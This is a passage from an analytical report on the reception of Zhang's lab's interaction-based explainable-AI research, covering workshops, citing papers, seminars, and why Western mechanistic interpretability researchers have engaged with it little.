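In July 2021, Zhang was the contact person for a one-day ICML workshop, *Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021). Zhang opened it with a two-minute *Welcome* (2021). *Proceedings of ICML 2021 Workshop on Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2021) collects the papers and lists eight names, including Wu and two of Zhang's students.

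The workshop's list of open problems closely follows the complaints on the lab's website: explainable AI has no accepted theoretical definition, nobody knows how to check whether an explanation is correct, and explanations of single outputs have no firm link to how well a network generalizes.

Zhu, Zhang's former supervisor, gave the first talk, but the speakers were not a group of Zhang's allies. Cynthia Rudin, who argues for using interpretable models rather than explaining opaque ones, spoke about ten grand challenges. Mukund Sundararajan, one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, gave a talk called "Analysis Not Explainability". Finale Doshi-Velez, Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and Grégoire Montavon also spoke, and Yan Liu gave a talk on explaining networks through feature interactions. So prominent researchers in the United States and Germany had direct contact with Zhang by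 2021, though we can't infer what they thought of his method from their accepting his invitation.

### What other groups do with the work

Zhang argues on the lab's website that unsolved mathematical problems keep a research direction alive, not its number of papers or citations. Citation totals are a poor guide here for other reasons too. Zhang's own total mixes the interaction papers with his older and quite different work on image networks. People who have only run popular software such as SHAP also cite the papers behind it, so comparing those papers' totals with the lab's would mostly compare numbers of users. Looking at what the citing researchers do is more informative.

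In *INTER*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) apply the Harsanyi formula to hallucination in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. The researchers work at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering, Alibaba and the University of Hong Kong.

They treat the whole image as one input variable and the whole prompt as the other. The score is the raw value the model gives each candidate for the next token, before it converts these values into probabilities. The interaction between image and prompt is the part of that score that comes only from combining the two.

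Dong and colleagues first checked that such interactions exist, and found that their average size ranged from 0.06 to 2.10 across four models and two benchmarks. This check is very easy to pass, since any model that does more than add up the separate effects of image and prompt will have interactions. The next two results are more informative. Interactions varied more across the candidate tokens when the model was producing a content word than a connecting word, though the separation was only moderate. On yes-or-no questions, answers with stronger interactions were more often correct, and interaction strength was more closely linked to accuracy than the effect of the image or the prompt alone.

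INTER is a text-generation method based on these observations, and it needs no retraining. It uses the variation to find the tokens that matter, then makes the choice of those tokens depend more on the interaction. Dong and colleagues report average gains of up to 3.4% over the best previous decoding method in tests on five models and six benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the Harsanyi formula can be useful, but it doesn't test the lab's main claims. Two variables have only three interactions, so neither sparsity nor the doubling of computation with each extra variable matters here. INTER also doesn't need OR interactions. The work seems to be independent of the lab, although Jin Wang, one of its three joint first authors, shares a fairly common name with someone who co-authored a 2022 lab paper.

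The oral paper also has a successor, *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which applies multi-order interactions to networks that process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It reports that these networks usually miss the kinds of interaction most informative for their task, and it adopts the lab's term "representation bottleneck" for this failure. It uses the pairwise measure but not the theory of sparse concepts.

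Not every paper on interactions is a response to Zhang. Sumiyasu (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, looks for pixels that matter together and starts from Shapley values, as many researchers do. Interactions were part of game theory long before anyone applied them to neural networks, so the word in a paper's title doesn't show that the paper draws on Zhang's work.

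Five outside papers give a rough picture of how researchers use the program:

| Paper | Affiliation | What it does with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues (SPEX) | Mostly University of California, Berkeley | Cites three papers in support of sparsity |
| Butler and colleagues (ProxySPEX) | Overlaps with the SPEX team | Cites work by Ren and colleagues in support of sparsity |
| Chang and colleagues | KAIST, South Korea | Cites three papers in one sentence of an appendix |
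| Wang and colleagues | Tongji University, Shanghai | Computes interactions to study distillation |
| Dong and colleagues | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, University of Hong Kong | Computes interactions to reduce hallucination |

The three papers from abroad mention the program in passing, and the two from China compute interactions themselves. None of the five criticizes the program. This pattern is only suggestive, because the sample is small and was not chosen at random. The two Berkeley papers also come from overlapping teams, and the Tongji group includes a former co-author of the lab, so there are fewer independent groups than papers.

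The table leaves out self-citation, which is heavy in at least one case. In their AAAI 2025 paper, Ren and colleagues write that several studies regard explaining learning dynamics as "the last piece of the puzzle" and as a challenge that has "hampered the field for years". All five papers they cite for this come from Zhang's lab. Any lab that develops one method for years will cite itself often, but here a claim about the whole field rests on one group's opinion.

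### Talks and seminars

In April 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, published a short talk by Huiqi Deng, the first author of the oral paper. In *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, Deng (2025) complains that popular explanation methods can highlight the same regions of a picture whether one asks about the cat or the dog, and that explanations seldom help engineers improve a network. She claims that interactions solve both problems "to some extent". She also says that interactions get exponentially harder to learn as they become more complex, and that adversarial attacks mainly disrupt the complex ones.

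The talk reached an audience concerned with AI safety, which few of the conference papers would have reached. But Deng had belonged to Zhang's lab before becoming an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, and she presented the findings as those of "our group". FAR.AI hosted the talk but did not evaluate or adopt the method, and the published transcript contains no questions from the audience.

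The Seoul National University seminar of April 2026 is a better example of interest from researchers unconnected with the lab. The speaker reviewed the theorem of Ren and colleagues and placed it among eight interaction papers from 2021 to 2024, sorted into foundations, understanding, applications and network design. According to one slide, sparsity matters because it allows researchers to interpret interactions as symbolic primitives, the basic units of a network's reasoning. This is the lab's own argument, and the slides contain no objection to it. The seminar shows that a Korean group considered the program worth studying, but not that the group used it.

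Duan (2024), in *DNN中的理论可解释性* ("Theoretical interpretability in DNNs"), explained the first AAAI paper in more detail at a seminar for a laboratory at the Beijing Institute of Technology. The paper's method merges a group of words into a single player, calculates its Shapley value, and subtracts the Shapley value that each word has when the rest of the group is absent. For the two-word review "not good" in the earlier example, this gives −1.5 − 0 − 2 = −3.5, the same as the Harsanyi interaction. In a longer sentence the two measures can differ, because the Shapley value does not keep all the other words masked.

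The seminar also covered the measure's results for BERT. The model usually treated a short clause or noun phrase as one unit, with boundaries at conjunctions and punctuation marks, which agrees with how people parse a sentence.

Duan adopted much of the lab's view of the subject. In the slides, he objects that explanations based on meaning can justify themselves but cannot confirm one another, which is close to Zhang's own wording, and all seven works in the reference list come from Zhang's lab. He does list two open problems: whether symbolic concepts can strictly explain a network, and which way of masking is best.

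### The paper in the American repository

The US National Science Foundation keeps a copy of the AAAI 2025 paper in its public repository. In that paper, Ren and colleagues stop using words or image patches as input variables because a network's interactions can change completely from one stage of training to the next, and a list for every stage would be too long to read.

Instead, they save the network at several points in training and record the activity of one middle layer at each point. They then find the ten directions in which this activity varies most and use the activity's components along them as variables. To mask a component, they set it to its value for the average training input. Ten variables need 1,024 masked versions, however large the original input is. In seven tests, keeping only these ten components reduced accuracy by at most five percentage points.

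The team sorted the resulting interactions into five types. "Reliable" interactions persist throughout training, "withdrawn" ones appear early and then disappear, "forgotten" ones start strong and fade, "betraying" ones switch from supporting a category to opposing it, and "fluctuating" ones never settle. The lists are much sparser than those for words or patches, but the new variables have no clear meaning, and the team concedes that the interactions mix different semantics. An AND of the second and seventh components of a hidden layer is much harder to picture than an AND of "not" and "good".

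The repository mainly holds work the foundation has funded. Two of the paper's authors, Andrew Lizarraga and Ying Nian Wu, are at the University of California, Los Angeles, so a grant there is the most likely reason for the deposit. Jiyu Liu, a third author with an American affiliation, had moved to Dartmouth College after doing the work in Shanghai. Wu had co-written the 2018 paper about interpretable image networks with Zhang. An old collaboration therefore explains the American copy better than new interest in the method does.

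## Why Western interpretability researchers have engaged little

Western interpretability researchers fall into two groups. Academic researchers who study attribution use the same game theory as Zhang's lab. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, many of them at AI companies and safety organisations, study what happens inside a network. Nobody seems to have investigated why either group has engaged so little with the program. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from published work, and we can't tell from a missing citation why it is missing.

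### How little is it?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the unsolved problems across the whole field. Its 29 authors include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT and Harvard. The bibliography runs to more than 35 pages but lists none of the lab's papers under the lab's regular first authors, such as Ren, Deng, Li, Chen and Zhang, and nothing by Harsanyi.

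This is only one review, from January 2025, and researchers read more than they cite. Much of their discussion also happens on the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Sharkey and colleagues cite more than 30 posts from them. Neither forum seems to have a post about the lab, though a search can easily miss a comment or a link.

Attribution researchers have engaged a little with the work of Zhang's lab, while mechanistic researchers have hardly engaged with it at all. In attribution research, SPEX, a paper from Berkeley, cites the lab to support its starting assumption, and the KAIST paper on negative interactions mentions the lab in an appendix.

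Zhang's lab has read at least some Western interpretability research. In its 2023 paper on proving sparsity, the lab criticizes studies by David Bau. Bau co-wrote the 2025 review, which cites those studies but not the lab's criticism.

### A different question

Mechanistic researchers may want to know something that they can't learn from interactions. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads. In the first, researchers design networks to be understandable. In the second, which produced most attribution methods, they try to answer the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Mechanistic work belongs to the third, in which researchers study how a model solves a general class of problems. Zhang's method starts from one input and one output score, so it fits the second thread best.

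In an experiment called activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is" but replaces the activity of one internal component with its activity on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that component carries information about the country. By contrast, an interaction between "capital" and "France" would show that the two words together raise the score for "Paris", but not where or how the model combines them.

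Sharkey and colleagues also mention a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this method only in retrospect. As in the "not good" example, a network that had memorised every sum could have the same interactions, so the interactions would not reveal the Fourier method.

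Stephen Casper, Lee Sharkey, Bau and Max Tegmark, who all worked on the review, also co-wrote the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Black-box access means seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, which is all that computing interactions requires when the variables are words or pixels. The paper is about audits and doesn't discuss Zhang, but it makes a lack of interest in his method unsurprising.

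However, the two research programs have more questions in common than this suggests. Several of the open problems in the review resemble topics the lab has worked on for years:

| Open question in the review | Related work from the lab |
|---|---|
| How can attribution capture effects beyond a first-order approximation? | Harsanyi and AND-OR interactions, which measure joint effects |
| Do different networks learn similar features and circuits? | Comparisons of interactions across image networks and language models |
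| Which parts of a network generalize, and which memorize? | A 2024 study of memorization and in-context reasoning in language models |
| How do a model's mechanisms change during training? | Papers on how interactions appear and disappear as a network trains |
| Can perturbation methods keep a model within its training distribution? | No solution, since the lab's masking has the same problem |

The match is only partial, because most of these questions are about internal features and mechanisms. That is a good reason not to use the lab's method, but one might still expect a review of this size to cite the lab at least once as a related attempt, if only to explain why that attempt falls short.

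### Technical doubt

The disputes over baselines, masked inputs, computational demands and the sparsity proofs could also have put readers off. Mechanistic researchers know some of these problems from other methods. Sharkey and colleagues warn that perturbation methods can push models outside their training distribution and cause unusual behaviour. They add that an adversary can train a model to produce any attribution map, and that many gradient-based methods give only a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor. These warnings concern attribution in general, and the last one is a reason to study interactions.

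But mechanistic researchers tolerate similar faults in their own methods. Ablation, for example, often means setting a component's activity to zero, which raises the same question as masking a pixel with black. Patching usually takes one run of the model for every component, and Sharkey and colleagues say this can require a prohibitive amount of computation for large models or long texts. They also concede that current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations, and that researchers in the field have often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

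These problems have produced a large critical literature, and people keep working on the methods. If technical doubt explained the neglect of Zhang's program, at least one mechanistic interpretability researcher would probably have published that doubt, but none seems to have done so. Some may have rejected the work quietly, since a reader who loses confidence in a paper usually just stops reading. But the flaws in the sparsity theorem can't have deterred many people, because finding them means working through a long appendix, which few people do for a paper that doesn't otherwise interest them.

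### Presentation

The lab's claims often sound stronger than its results. The title of the preprint *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts in AI Models* suggests that the result covers all AI models, but the abstract gives three conditions for the theorem. For the conference version, Ren and colleagues changed "symbolic concepts in AI models" to "interaction primitives in DNNs" (deep neural networks), which is narrower and implies less about meaning.

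The stronger wording returned in the slides for the lab's NeurIPS 2024 paper on learning dynamics. Ren and colleagues describe many earlier studies of concepts as based on intuition and empirical observation, but say that "recent studies" have "observed" and "proved" that sparse interaction concepts emerge. The proof is presumably the lab's own, and they don't give its conditions in that line. A sceptical reader who looked up the proof and found those conditions might well trust the lab's next claim less.

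Vocabulary is probably a bigger obstacle than tone. In the review, "concept-based interpretability" means choosing a human concept, such as "sentiment", and looking for the parts of a network that represent it. The lab uses "concept" for any salient interaction. Li and Zhang describe earlier studies as claiming that each interaction pattern was a "symbolic concept" encoded by the network. A mechanistic researcher could easily read this as a claim about internal representations, then find that the evidence isn't about them. Someone who searched for "features" or "circuits" might never find the lab's papers.

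The lab also cites itself heavily, so a newcomer has few outside accounts to start from. But none of this is unusual enough to explain the neglect by itself. Mechanistic interpretability researchers use jargon too, such as "polysemanticity" for a neuron's tendency to respond to several unrelated things. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people even use the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently. The titles of the lab's papers also haven't stopped conference reviewers from accepting them year after year.

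### Separate networks

Another possibility is that the two sides rarely meet. None of the review's 29 authors gives an affiliation in mainland China. Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London, compiled the review for Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy. The forum posts in its bibliography come largely from the same circle of researchers. A Shanghai lab that publishes at conferences but doesn't post on the forums could go unnoticed for a long time.

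Insiders have complained about this separation. Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of Alignment Forum posts, that safety-minded interpretability was too isolated from academic work. Potts, a Stanford linguist, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that interpretability has for years been "entwined" with the project of making AI safer. He wrote the piece for a meeting that the companies Goodfire and Anthropic organised on the field's next five years. One of his four recommendations is to "diversify away from AI safety". Another is to do more deep theoretical work, which Zhang's lab says it offers, though Potts doesn't mention the lab.

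*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, published in the newsletter Logogram, reports its author's impression that some of these scientists' views have never been tested in debate on LessWrong. The remark concerns opinions about AI risk rather than methods for explaining networks.

Separation between research networks can't fully explain the limited engagement, because the networks overlap. The lab writes in English and publishes at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the review cites many papers from all three. FAR.AI hosted Deng's talk on interactions in April 2025, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote the review, listed FAR.AI as his affiliation. The talk came three months after the review, so it couldn't have influenced the review, but it shows that a safety organisation could find this work and was willing to host a talk on it.

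The review does cite work from China on the internals of neural networks, such as a 2024 paper by Zhuoran Jin and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That paper is about attention heads that cause conflicts between a language model's stored knowledge and the information in its prompt. One citation is limited evidence, but it suggests that at least some Chinese research reaches this community.

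### Citation habits between countries

American researchers may cite Chinese work less in general. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that, in the raw data for chemistry, articles by Chinese authors received half as many citations from the United States as articles from other countries. After careful controls for quality, they still received 28% fewer. Only Chinese researchers with unusually deep networks in the United States could overcome the gap, and only partly.

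A 28% gap in citations is large for a whole discipline, but it is too small to explain why a review would not cite Zhang's work at all. If reviews like the one by Sharkey and colleagues cited a similar European program three times on average, with random variation, the chance of no citations would be about 5%. Cutting the average by 28%, to 2.16, would raise that chance to about 12%. If the European program averaged only half a citation, the same cut would raise the chance from 61% to 70%. The gap makes little difference in either case, so something else would have to explain most of the lack of citations.

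The chemistry results may also not carry over to machine learning, where researchers usually post their papers online for free, often with code, and Chinese and American groups compete at the same conferences. If they do carry over, Zhang's ties to the University of California, Los Angeles, should have reduced the gap for him.

In a second study, *Paper tiger?*, the same economists (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) define home bias as citing one's own country more than its size would predict. A country that produced a fifth of the world's papers, for instance, would show home bias if more than about a fifth of its researchers' citations went to domestic work. They found that China has the largest home bias of any major country, in nearly all the fields they studied. After adjusting for this bias, China ranks fourth in the world for citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom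 and Germany. The economics newsletter Noahpinion, in *Is the West falling behind in science?*, quotes their finding that the bias was already strong in 2000 and has grown steadily since.

This study doesn't measure Western neglect, but it suggests another explanation for why only the two papers from China, among the five outside papers in the previous section, computed interactions. Home bias could produce that pattern through unusually strong interest in China, even if foreign researchers treated Zhang's papers like anyone else's.

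### How Western attribution methods have fared

If nationality were the main reason, mechanistic researchers should treat similar Western work much better. The review by Sharkey and colleagues is only weak evidence that they do. It cites SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, all attribution methods with authors at American institutions, but these are some of the best-known methods in the field, and the review discusses them fairly briefly, mostly as background.

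Western work on interactions is the fairer comparison, and the review leaves that out too. It doesn't cite the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap or SHAP-IQ, whose inventors worked mainly in the United States and Germany. Mukund Sundararajan helped to invent both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-Taylor index, but the review cites only the first. His nationality, language and employer can't explain that difference, although the Integrated Gradients paper is also far more famous.

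When mechanistic researchers use attribution methods, they tend to choose ones they can apply inside a network. Sharkey and colleagues list Integrated Gradients among the fast substitutes for activation patching. They also cite *Neuron Shapley*, a 2020 paper by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou that uses the Shapley value to rank a network's neurons instead of its inputs. So mechanistic researchers have no general objection to game theory, but they seem to lack a use for applying it to words and pixels.

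This makes the difference in research questions the best-supported of the five explanations. It fits the omission of Western interaction indices, the inclusion of *Neuron Shapley* and the citation of Chinese work on attention heads. Separate networks probably matter too. The comparison can't rule them out because many Western attribution researchers also work outside the safety community. Presentation and technical doubt can only affect people who have opened the papers, and nobody knows how many have. General citation habits seem the weakest explanation for mechanistic interpretability researchers, though they may somewhat influence attribution researchers.

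The lack of engagement may also need little explanation. Potts says that interpretability researchers are used to reactions to their whole field ranging "from skepticism to dismissal". Thousands of papers appear at the leading conferences every year, and neighbouring communities ignore most of them. Zhang's lab is more visible than most because it has had eighteen papers accepted, but that doesn't entitle it to a response.

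### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be a short survey of the review's authors, asking whether they had heard of the program before 2025 and whether they had read any of its papers. If most had never heard of it, separate networks or citation habits would be the likely cause. If they knew the work and had chosen not to engage with it, they could say whether the reason was its subject, its proofs or its style.

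ICLR publishes its reviewers' reports, so anyone could count the complaints about baselines, proofs and overstated claims in the reports on the lab's papers. These reports are the best available record of how the work strikes a careful reader, because the reviewers were specialists who had to read the papers. However, the reports on accepted papers would probably be too favourable, and because reviewers are anonymous, the reports can't show what Western researchers in particular thought.

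Mechanistic interpretability researchers in China offer a cleaner comparison because they share a country and a language with Zhang's lab but study the same internal features and circuits as researchers at Anthropic. If they cite the lab as rarely as their Western colleagues do, the likely reason is its subject matter. Frequent citations would make professional networks and home bias look much more important.

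SPEX is a Western method that addresses the same kind of question as the lab's work. If mechanistic researchers started citing SPEX while still ignoring the Shanghai papers, that would be evidence against the explanation that they overlook the lab because it studies different questions. However, SPEX also handles much longer inputs, so they might cite it because it needs less computation.

Finally, someone could compute interactions inside the network instead of among its input variables. The study of attention heads in GPT-2 has already done this on a small scale, and the lab's AAAI 2025 paper computed interactions among directions in a hidden layer. A mechanistic researcher could compute interactions among the heads of a circuit already mapped by other methods and check whether the strongest ones match the known connections. If they matched and other mechanistic researchers began to use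 the method, the main barrier would have been the choice to compute interactions among input variables.
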